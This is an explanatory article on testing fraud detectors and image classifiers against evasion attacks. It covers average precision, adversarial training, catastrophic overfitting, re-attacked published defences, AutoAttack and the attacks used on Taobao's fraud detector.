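# Testing fraud detectors against strong attacks: how to tell whether adversarial training helps

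## Fraud detectors, evasion attacks and what an attack can prove

A fraud detector is a model that takes the record of a card payment, an online order or a loan application and returns a fraud score, usually a number between 0 and 1. The operator sends records that score above a threshold to an investigator or refuses them outright, and lets the rest through. The detector learns from past records labelled fraudulent or legitimate, so it picks up the patterns of earlier fraud, which fraudsters have good reason to change.

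An evasion attack is a change to a fraudulent record, made after the detector has been trained, that lowers the record's fraud score. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a crude method in which a fraudster with many stolen cards makes trial payments, watches which ones the bank blocks, and works out which kinds of payment the model classifies as genuine. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training. The developer runs an attack on known frauds (the training attack), labels the disguised copies as fraud, and trains the detector on them together with the ordinary data. Finding out whether this helped requires a second attack, the test attack, on the finished detector. A poor test attack misses evasions that a patient fraudster would find.

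### Scores, thresholds and average precision

Ordinary accuracy is a useless measure of a fraud detector because fraud is so rare. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found that 0.016% of payments by number with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent in the first half of 2024 and 0.014% in the second, or about one in 6,000 to 7,000. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reported that the number of fraudulent card payments in the euro area was still fairly stable a year later. A detector that let every payment through would classify more than 99.98% of the payments in the 2025 report correctly but catch no fraud.

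Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged records that are frauds, and recall is the share of all frauds that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision, because the detector flags more legitimate records along with the extra frauds. The choice of threshold is a business decision. *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019), which worked on the detector of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, chose the threshold at which precision equals recall. A bank whose investigators can read 500 cases a day might instead take the 500 highest-scoring cases and measure the precision among them, which the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) lists as precision at K.

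Average precision (AP, also PR-AUC) covers all thresholds at once. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. *Downstream Task-Oriented Generative Model Selections on Synthetic Data Training for Fraud Detection* (2024) gives the calculation: a mean of the precisions at each threshold, with the increase in recall since the previous threshold as the weight. In symbols, with P for precision and R for recall:

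AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Take ten records, three of them fraudulent, in order of score.

| Place | Fraud score | Record | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | fraud | 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | fraud | 1.00 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | legitimate | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.71 | legitimate | 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.64 | fraud | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.22, 0.10, 0.05 | all legitimate | falls to 0.30 | 1 |

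Recall rises only at the frauds in the list, by a third each time, so average precision is the mean of the precisions at the three frauds, (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.867. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags three records, two of them frauds, so precision and recall are both two thirds. If a fraudster disguises the second fraud so that its score falls from 0.93 to 0.15, it drops to eighth place and the fraud in fifth place moves up to fourth. The precisions at the three frauds become 1.00, 0.50 and 0.375. Average precision falls to 0.625, and recall at the threshold falls to one third.

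The main alternative to average precision is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn fraud outscores a randomly drawn legitimate record. When fraud is rare, AUROC can be high even though most alarms are false. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a rare class does not by itself make average precision the better measure, although many papers conclude that it does. It proves that AUROC counts every misordering of a positive and a negative record equally, while average precision gives more weight to misorderings near the top of the list. The choice should depend on what the model is for. Average precision suits a fraud team with few investigators,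 because the team works from the top of the list. The case for it is weaker where one missed fraud costs far more than many false alarms. McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by average precision can favour groups in which the positive label is more common.

Average precision also depends on how common fraud is in the test data. Guo and colleagues tested on about one fraudulent transaction for every thirty legitimate ones, roughly two hundred times the rate among European card payments. Comparing average precision across data sets therefore means little, although it is fine to compare two detectors on the same data.

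### The evasion problem and adversarial training

Write x for a fraudulent record, f(x) for its score and Δ for the set of changes open to the fraudster. The evasion problem, in the form that Guo and colleagues give it, is to find

min over δ in Δ of f(x + δ)

The attack succeeds if it reaches a score below the threshold. Two kinds of restriction define Δ. The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change a record, or what the change may cost. Domain constraints are the rules a record must satisfy to be possible. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a transaction cannot have a negative amount. They also point out that banks' detectors rely heavily on features that combine many of an account's past transactions, which restricts what a fraudster can do with the next one.

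In the Taobao data, each record counts a buyer's recent interactions with each category of goods, and the fraudster may add interactions up to a fixed total. Even this simple rule allows too many changes to enumerate, since ten extra interactions can be distributed across a hundred categories in about 43 trillion ways.

Adversarial training puts this search inside another one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over models of a maximum over changes:

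min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w is the model's parameters, y is the true label, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the true label less probability. The inner maximization finds the change to each record that produces the highest loss. The outer minimization finds the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In fraud detection, only fraudsters alter their records, since legitimate customers have no reason to disguise themselves. The change that maximizes the loss on a fraud also minimizes its fraud score, so the inner maximization is the same as the evasion problem.

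If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the average worst loss close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the detector, at least on the data in question. In practice, developers solve it only roughly, because they have to solve it again at every training step. Each step updates the parameters, so changes that fooled the model before may no longer fool it.

Guo and colleagues trained on 30,000 batches of 500 records, half of them frauds, so adversarial training at those settings requires attacking about 7.5 million frauds. Their fast attack took 0.1 seconds per record at a budget of 30 added interactions, and the two stronger attacks that they reserved for testing took 129 and 161 seconds. Run one after another, 7.5 million attacks would take about nine days with the fast attack and about 31 years with the 129-second one. These times are for single records, and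 Guo and colleagues note that some attacks gain more than others from parallel processing, but it would be hard to make up a more than thousandfold difference with extra hardware.

*A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) identifies the same burden in neural networks, where each training step includes several attack steps, and proposes alternating attack and training steps instead. All such methods take shortcuts in searching for attacks. They train the model to resist the attacks they find, and only a test can show whether it resists others.

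### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a test attack changes the fraud that scored 0.93 into a version that scores 0.15, within the budget and the domain constraints. This proves that an evasion exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the new version through the detector. If the attack fails, there may be no evasion to find, or the attack may have missed one, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

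A detector's true robustness here means the share of the frauds it catches that it would still catch after any allowed change. An attack can miss evasions but can't find ones that don't exist, so the measured robustness is either equal to the true figure or higher. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states this in terms of loss. The true adversarial risk is the average loss under the worst allowed change, and the measured risk is the average loss under the changes a particular attack finds. The measured risk is "biased downwards", and the paper calls the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. The shortfall can be large. One image-recognition defence classified 75% of attacked images correctly under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but fewer than 10% under the paper's attack.

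A bigger test set reduces random sampling error but does not reveal evasions that the attacks missed. Better and more varied attacks do help. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends scoring attacks record by record, counting a record as evaded if any attack succeeds on it. Each additional attack can then lower the upper bound on robustness but never raise it. A mathematical proof that no evasion exists gives a lower bound, though Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs are often computationally infeasible even for modest networks.

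*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes another source of error. Attacks commonly maximise a smooth substitute for misclassification. With three or more classes, the change that maximises the substitute may leave the classification correct even when another allowed change would make it wrong. A detector with a single fraud score doesn't have this problem, because if any allowed change gets below the threshold, the change with the lowest score does too. The remaining source of error is that the attack may not search well enough to find such a change.

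Average precision obeys the same rule, provided that the attack changes only frauds. Sort the m frauds by score and let Nₖ be the number of legitimate records that score above the k-th of them. The precision at that fraud is k / (k + Nₖ), and average precision is the mean of these m fractions. Now lower the score of any fraud, or of several. The k-th highest fraud score falls or stays where it was. The legitimate scores have not moved, so no Nₖ can shrink and no fraction can grow. In the ten-record example N₂ rose from 0 to 2 and N₃ from 2 to 5, even though one fraud had moved up a place. (The argument assumes that no two records have the same score. Software that treats tied records as a single step can produce small exceptions.)

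An ideal attack, which brings every fraud to its lowest reachable score, therefore also yields the lowest average precision. The theorem of McDermott and colleagues about the top of the list also applies here, so a high-scoring fraud that falls below one legitimate record lowers average precision more than a low-scoring fraud that does the same. As Guo and colleagues point out, average precision can consequently rank two attacks differently than the success rate does. The success rate is the share of attacked frauds, among those the detector caught before the attack, that it misses afterward.

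Some attacks return changes that raise a record's score. A one-step attack raised the average precision of Guo and colleagues' adversarially trained detector from 0.89 to 0.902. The higher figure is still a valid upper bound, but it is looser than the 0.89 measured without an attack. The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the original record whenever an attack raises its score, since leaving a record unchanged is always allowed.

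### The error in a measured benefit

Claims for adversarial training compare two detectors, an ordinary one and a trained one, and each measurement has its own error. Let r₀ and r₁ be their true robustness, and let the test attack overstate these by g₀ and g₁, neither of which can be negative. Then

measured benefit = (r₁ + g₁) − (r₀ + g₀) = true benefit + (g₁ − g₀)

The errors cancel only if the attack overstates both detectors by the same amount. Consider 100 frauds that both detectors catch before any attack.

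| | Ordinary detector | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that can evade | 80 | 60 |
| Evasions that a weak attack finds | 40 | 5 |
| True robustness | 20% | 40% |
| Measured robustness | 60% | 95% |
| Overstatement (g₀, g₁) | 40 points | 55 points |

The measured benefit is 35 points and the true benefit is 20. The 15-point difference is g₁ − g₀. If the weak attack had found 35 evasions of the trained detector instead of 5, g₁ would have been 25, the measured benefit would have been 5 points, and the evaluator would have dismissed a defence with a true benefit of 20 points.

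The attack found 40 frauds that can evade the ordinary detector and 5 that can evade the trained one. These counts are lower bounds, and either true number could be as high as 100. The true benefit of training could therefore be anywhere from −60 to +95 points. If 80 frauds could evade each detector, training would have achieved nothing, but the same weak attack could still produce an apparent benefit of 35 points.

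There is reason to expect the comparison to overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because only one of the two detectors has been trained against a particular attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to its training attack, and that testing it with the same attack is likely to overestimate its robustness. This raises g₁ but not g₀. The comparison can also understate the benefit, for instance when an ordinary network's gradients are too small for a gradient attack to follow.

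### Kinds of attack

An attack's strength depends on how many of the existing evasions it finds, and can vary from one detector to the next. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model. Some attacks are weak by design. The fast gradient sign method, for example, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) only once and takes a single step. Its inventors meant it to illustrate a property of neural networks, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

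An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. A well-known attack run at its default settings is not adaptive in this sense, however well it worked against earlier models. Nor is an attack adaptive just because it has an adaptive step size, since it may not take the defence into account at all. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to develop an adaptive attack. The attacker studies how the defence works, forms hypotheses about why it might fail, builds a loss function that would produce evasions when minimised, and chooses a method of minimising it. The attacker then repeats the process, using what was learned from the first attempts.

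Search-based attacks try candidate changes, such as one more interaction in some category of goods, and keep those that lower the fraud score. They need no gradients and work directly with whole numbers. But because they choose each step for its own effect, they can miss combinations of changes that lower the score only when made together. Optimisation-based attacks treat evasion as a continuous minimisation problem and follow gradients to a solution. They can adjust many features at once, but the solution may include a fractional count, such as 2.4 added interactions, and rounding it to produce a possible record can lose part of the reduction in the score.

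Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be full scores or just the decision to pass or block. Lunghi and colleagues add a grey area between the two, such as an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its weights. A detector that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But a particular black-box search may well find evasions that a particular white-box gradient attack misses. Carlini and colleagues treat that outcome as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which evasions exist but the model's gradients don't lead attacks to them.

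## Image classifiers that resisted only the attack they were trained on

Weak robustness tests are best documented in image recognition. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups attacked published defences again and found that many had looked robust only because the original attacks were poor at finding images that fooled them. Some were classifiers trained on a one-step attack. They resisted that attack almost perfectly but failed against attacks that took more steps or started from a different point.

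The experiments mostly use three public data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The usual perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attack may change any pixel. At ε = 8/255, the attack may change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

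### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes its single step by moving every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the worst allowed change. Each pixel would contribute separately, and the best move for each would be a full step up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on linearity only over short distances. It takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

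xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₖ, y)) )

Here Π resets any pixel changed by more than the budget to the nearest value within it. Evaluators usually start PGD from a random point within the budget and repeat it from several such points. Each step needs its own gradient, so training on an N-step PGD attack takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

A made-up case with one pixel shows how FGSM can miss an evasion that PGD finds. Suppose the attack may brighten the pixel by up to 8 levels, and the loss after a change of δ is 0.1 + δ(8 − δ)/8. The loss is 0.1 at δ = 0, rises to 2.1 at δ = 4 and returns to 0.1 at δ = 8. With two classes, the classifier is wrong wherever the loss exceeds 0.69. Because the loss is rising at δ = 0, FGSM moves the pixel all the way to δ = 8, where the classifier is right. PGD with steps of 2 evades the classifier on its first step, where the loss is 1.6.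 Training on FGSM penalises the loss only at δ = 8, so it does nothing to lower the peak at δ = 4.

### A low training loss with the evasions still there

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that one-step adversarial training has two different solutions. In one, no allowed change to an image produces a high loss. In the other, the loss curves so sharply near the images that a linear approximation is useless, and the one-step attack produces harmless changes. The training loss is low in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which solution the training has reached.

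They examined Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained on a one-step attack with budgets of up to 16/256. This attack is a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the share of images each model misclassified.

| Test attack, at a budget of 16/256 | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
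| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another model | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Against the attack used in training, the trained model's error rate was only 4.6 percentage points higher than on unaltered images. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%, although the total change allowed to each image was the same and the attack still computed only one gradient. This attack caused more errors than two gradient steps on the trained model, but fewer on the ordinary model. Close to the original images, the trained model's gradients were therefore a poorer guide for the attack than a random direction.

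Training had made the one-step attack itself weaker, beyond teaching the model to resist the images it produced. The trained model's gradients had not vanished, since they were larger on average than the ordinary model's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed the wrong way. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the trained model. Images attacked using the trained model also fooled other, undefended classifiers less often.

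To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples from other, fixed models, so that the model being trained could not weaken the attack. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from models not used in training fell from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with a random or repeated step succeeded about as often as before. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A model trained this way on MNIST classified over 90% of images correctly under its training attack, but only 18% under a 20-step PGD attack.

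### Catastrophic overfitting

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training can work after all, but that its success depends on small choices. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
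|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A developer who compared these models on unaltered images would have chosen the one trained with steps of 16/255, which PGD fooled every time. The one-step models took about 12 minutes to train and the seven-step model took 69, so developers have a reason to want training with the one-step attack to work.

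Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes through the training data, a fairly robust model loses all its accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, adds that accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly at the same time. Anyone who monitors training with FGSM, the training attack, will therefore see accuracy improve while the model loses its robustness to PGD.

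Wong and colleagues favour the explanation that the training examples lack variety. A full step from the original image moves each pixel by exactly ε up or down, or leaves it alone, so the training examples never include a change of half that size. They supported this by finding that the PGD changes that fooled collapsed models tended to be further inside the budget than those that fooled robust models. They could detect the collapse with little computation by running five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images after each pass through the data. Stopping training at that point preserved an accuracy of 39% to 40% against PGD in the two failed set-ups, although accuracy on unaltered images was then only about 71%.

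Results can also vary between training runs with identical settings. When Wong and colleagues repeated Tramèr's random-step training on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a single run could have produced almost any result. Their own version, which draws its random start from the whole perturbation budget and takes a full step, averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

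For two small MNIST networks, they also computed the exact robustness, using a solver that either finds an evasion or proves that none exists. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained on FGSM had a robust accuracy of 97.53% under PGD and a true robust accuracy of 96.8%, so PGD, a strong attack, overstated robustness by less than one point. The solver was too slow for larger budgets or for networks trained on harder data sets.

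Researchers have not agreed on the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls under the attack instead of rising. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and a penalty that discourages them prevents the collapse in the experiments. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapsed model to one with a backdoor, which responds to a trigger pattern left by the training attack and neglects the image's content. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the model's weights.

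There are at least as many remedies as explanations. *SORA* sorts the remedies into random noise, step sizes that adjust during training, regularisation penalties and better starting points for the attack. With so many competing explanations, a developer can't rely on the training method's design to rule out the collapse and has to test each trained model with a stronger attack.

### Published defences attacked again

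Other defences failed for simpler reasons. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked several of them, partly with SPSA, a gradient-free method. SPSA picks random directions, compares the model's outputs at points on opposite sides of the current image, and uses the differences to estimate which way to move. It therefore works on defences without a usable gradient, such as compressing each image as a JPEG before classifying it. With JPEG compression, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against attacks computed on the undefended classifier and 0% against SPSA.

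One of the defences, which had won a competition in 2017, used a neural network to clean each image before classification. It kept 75% accuracy when Uesato and colleagues tested it as the original evaluators had, by computing the attack on the classifier alone. When they ran ordinary PGD against the cleaner and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They needed no special technique because the whole system was differentiable.

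A detector of attacked images flagged 99.7% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1% when the attack was not designed to evade it. The detector flagged none when the attack also aimed for images to which it assigned a high likelihood.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not mathematically proved. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Some used operations with no gradient, some added randomness, and others ran such long computations that the gradients vanished or exploded.

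Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. If an operation had no gradient, they kept it when running the model but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If a defence used randomness, they averaged gradients over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%.

The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training. Multi-step training on PGD, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept its claimed accuracy of about 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or roughly 8/255. The other defence combined one-step training with examples from an earlier model. It also kept its claimed accuracy, but that was only 16% at about half that budget, where PGD training kept over 70%.

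Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion about PGD training using SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Their PGD-trained model had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA found an evasion that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. If the model had masked its gradients, SPSA should have found many more. The result supports the claim of 47% robust accuracy, which still leaves more than half of the images open to attack.

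### AutoAttack

By 2020 many researchers knew this history and still published inflated robustness figures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attributed this to the hand-tuning that attacks needed for every new defence. They identified two weaknesses in PGD. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point, however many steps it takes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also has almost no gradient when the model is very confident. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, rounding made nearly every gradient exactly zero. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its classifications, made PGD work.

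Their improved version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if its best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. They also introduced a loss based on the ratio of gaps between the model's raw scores, so the loss does not go flat when the model is very confident.

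The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy under the best standard PGD set-up was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Under Auto-PGD, it was 54.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD under both losses with two existing attacks, the white-box FAB and the black-box Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

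AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust image classifiers. Evaluations can still overstate robustness, though. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with its own testing software, cites evidence that even TRADES, an established adversarial training method, can mask gradients at some settings of batch size and learning rate. It also describes inflated results for defences that use diffusion models to clean images, where evaluators ran the random cleaning step only once or computed its gradients incorrectly.

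### Checks on the attack

Some faults in an attack can be found without comparing it with a better attack. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs, and a year later Carlini and colleagues included such checks in their general checklist. The checks rely on simple facts about which changes an attack may make.

An attack must do at least as well as making no change, because the unaltered image is always within the budget. It should also beat random changes, which use no knowledge of the model. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them evades the classifier on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is searching badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) repeats a more efficient procedure from the checklist, which starts with random points far from the image and moves closer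 each time it finds an evasion.

A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, since it includes every change that the smaller budget allowed. FGSM fails this check in the one-pixel example above, where it finds an evasion at a budget of 4 but none at a budget of 8. Plotting success against budget makes such failures easy to see. With an unlimited budget, the attack can turn any image into any other, including one that the model assigns to a different class, so accuracy must fall to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing to find evasions that exist.

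Finally, attacks that use more steps or more information should succeed more often, so multi-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, and gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones. The trained Inception model failed a check of this type, because a one-step attack fooled it 36.3% of the time when computed on a different network and 26.6% of the time when computed on the model itself.

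These checks can show that an attack is faulty but not that it is good. An attack that finds every evasion at large budgets but misses a fifth of them at small budgets could pass every check.

### From images to fraud records

The reasoning behind the checks also applies to fraud records, but several of the tools don't. FGSM changes every input by the same amount. Most counts in a fraud record may be zero, and the fraudster can't control many of the fields, so nearly all the altered records would be impossible. Carlini and colleagues note that for yes-or-no data, limiting the number of altered features often makes more sense than limiting the size of each change. They also point out that attackers in some settings can't set the model's inputs directly. Fraudsters, for example, can't directly set the features that banks compute from an account's past transactions.

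AutoAttack would also need changes, because its new loss divides by a gap that involves the third-highest class score, and a fraud detector has only two classes. Vanishing gradients are still a problem for fraud detectors, because a fraud score very close to 1 barely responds to small changes in the input. An attack on a neural fraud detector can avoid this by using the raw score before the model converts it to a probability.

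One of the re-attacked image defences, thermometer encoding, used discrete inputs, which makes it the closest parallel to fraud data. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors designed an attack for these inputs, trained the classifier against seven steps of it, and reported 80% robust accuracy against the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, which cut accuracy to 30%. PGD training without the encoding had kept 47%. The original results had included a warning sign, since adversarial images transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, well below the white-box figure of 80%.

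These checks need care when only some changes to a record are possible. The random changes must be ones a fraudster could make, or the attack under test will beat them too easily. The rule about larger budgets holds if a budget of 30 added interactions means "up to 30", but not if the attack must add exactly 30, because it could then no longer use the changes allowed at 20. The unlimited-budget check can fail even when the attack works properly, because the detector may rely on something the fraudster cannot alter, such as the age of the account. An evaluator can still use this check by lifting the domain constraints along with the budget. The attack can then copy a legitimate record that scores below the threshold, so it should succeed every time.

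Discrete records also have an advantage over images because an evaluator can try every allowed change when the budget is small. With a hundred categories of goods and up to two added interactions, a record has 5,151 possible versions, including the original. Scoring all of them gives the exact answer for that record, so the evaluator can measure how many evasions a faster attack misses.

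## Taobao's fraud detector: one fast attack for training, two stronger ones for testing

Guo and colleagues studied a type of fraud on Taobao in which sellers pay outside firms to generate fake orders and visits, so that the sellers' goods look popular and rise in the platform's rankings. The firms use hired workers and automated scripts. Experts told Guo and colleagues that such firms can produce around 200,000 visits a day and promote more than 1,000 items.

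The scripts already imitate shoppers. One, part of a mobile app, adds random dragging and browsing, along with visits to goods in selected categories. Guo and colleagues designed three attacks that choose such extra activity to lower the fraud score as far as possible. They used the fastest, the Iterative Fast Coordinate Method (IFCM), for adversarial training and kept the two stronger ones, Augmented Iterative Search (AIS) and Rounded Relaxation with Reparameterization (R3), for testing.

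### The detector and its data

The detector is a neural network that Taobao used in production. For each purchase, it receives counts of the buyer's interactions with each category of goods, usually over the past 30 days. Interactions include adding an item to the shopping cart and marking it as a favourite. Guo and colleagues report in an earlier draft that there are around 400 categories and that the average user has only two or three hundred interactions in total, so many of the counts must be zero.

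The network also receives features that the attacks don't change. Some are suspicion scores for the buyer and the item, which Taobao calculates separately from past records. Others are prices, which are hard to manipulate and barely affect the network's score when they change slightly.

Before a count x enters the network, the detector converts it to log(x + 1) / log M, where M is the largest count in the training data. This makes the first interaction in a category matter far more than later ones. Going from 0 to 1 moves the converted value about 70 times as far as going from 100 to 101. The next layer combines the categories, so the effect of browsing for shoes can depend on whether the buyer has also browsed for books. At the end, the network produces two numbers, z₀ for legitimate and z₁ for fraudulent, and turns them into the fraud score:

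f = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

All the data came from one 30-day period. Guo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million fraudulent and 1.5 million legitimate transactions from the first 25 days, and tested on 300,000 transactions from the last five.

About two thirds of the frauds (66.8%) had no recorded interactions, compared with 3.9% of legitimate transactions. Taobao's experts attributed these frauds to cheap, simple bots, which are easier to detect. The remaining frauds averaged 377 interactions, against 208 for real shoppers. An attack that adds 20 interactions therefore lengthens their histories by only about 5% on average, but it creates a history for the frauds that had none. Guo and colleagues attacked the empty records too, because the results indicate what a fraudster could gain by adding a few functions to a simple bot.

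### What the fraudster may add

The attacker may add whole interactions but not remove any, since a script can easily create new activity. According to the draft, allowing removals led to the same conclusions. Here δᵢ is the number of interactions added in category i, and q is the budget. Guo and colleagues considered four common ways to measure the size of a change and rejected two.

An L0 budget limits how many categories the attacker can change, but not how many interactions they can add to each one. A fraudster could add a million interactions in one category and it would count as one change. An L∞ budget limits the largest addition in any category. Even at its lowest setting of one, it would allow 400 extra interactions, one in each category, which is more than the average user has in total.

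The two measures they kept are

L1: δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ q

L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ q

The L1 budget is easier to interpret than the L2 budget because it limits the total number of added interactions. The L2 budget allows fewer interactions when they are concentrated in a few categories. At q = 6, it allows 36 interactions if each is in a different category, but only six if they are all in the same one. Guo and colleagues also used an L1 budget of 30, which allows 30 in either case. They tested L1 budgets of 10, 20 and 30 and L2 budgets of 4, 5 and 6 on the ordinary detector, with a few larger ones for the adversarially trained detector. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* that real fraudsters do not keep to small changes.

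An attack can make up to 30 additions from 400 categories, so each record has roughly 10⁴⁶ possible versions. The three attacks differ in how they choose which versions to try.

### IFCM: follow the slope one interaction at a time

IFCM adapts the gradient-sign attacks on images to whole numbers. For an L1 budget it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the fraud score, which gives the slope of the score in each category.
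2. Find the category with the most negative slope, where one more interaction promises the largest fall. If every slope is positive, stop.
3. Add one interaction in that category. Return to step 1 unless the budget is spent.

A gradient-sign attack on images changes every pixel at once, but IFCM changes one count per step because its budget limits the total change across all counts. If the score were a linear function of the counts, an interaction placed outside the category with the steepest downward slope would lower the score less than it could. Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Mind the Box* that, more generally, the steepest step under an L1 limit changes a single coordinate. They add that such steps work badly when the attack can take only a few of them. IFCM places one interaction at a time and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can switch to another category when the first stops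 helping.

For an L2 budget, the cost of an interaction depends on where the attacker has already added some. Adding one more in category i raises δᵢ² by 2δᵢ + 1. IFCM therefore divides the promised fall in the score by the increase in the L2 norm:

value per cost = −(slope in category i) / (√(‖δ‖² + 2δᵢ + 1) − ‖δ‖)

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the additions so far. The rule comes from the knapsack problem, where a simple way to fill a bag of limited capacity is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the attack has already added three interactions in one category and none elsewhere, so ‖δ‖ is 3. A fourth in the same category raises the norm by 1, while a first in a new category raises it by √10 − 3, or about 0.16. The new category is therefore the better choice unless its slope is less than about a sixth of the first category's.

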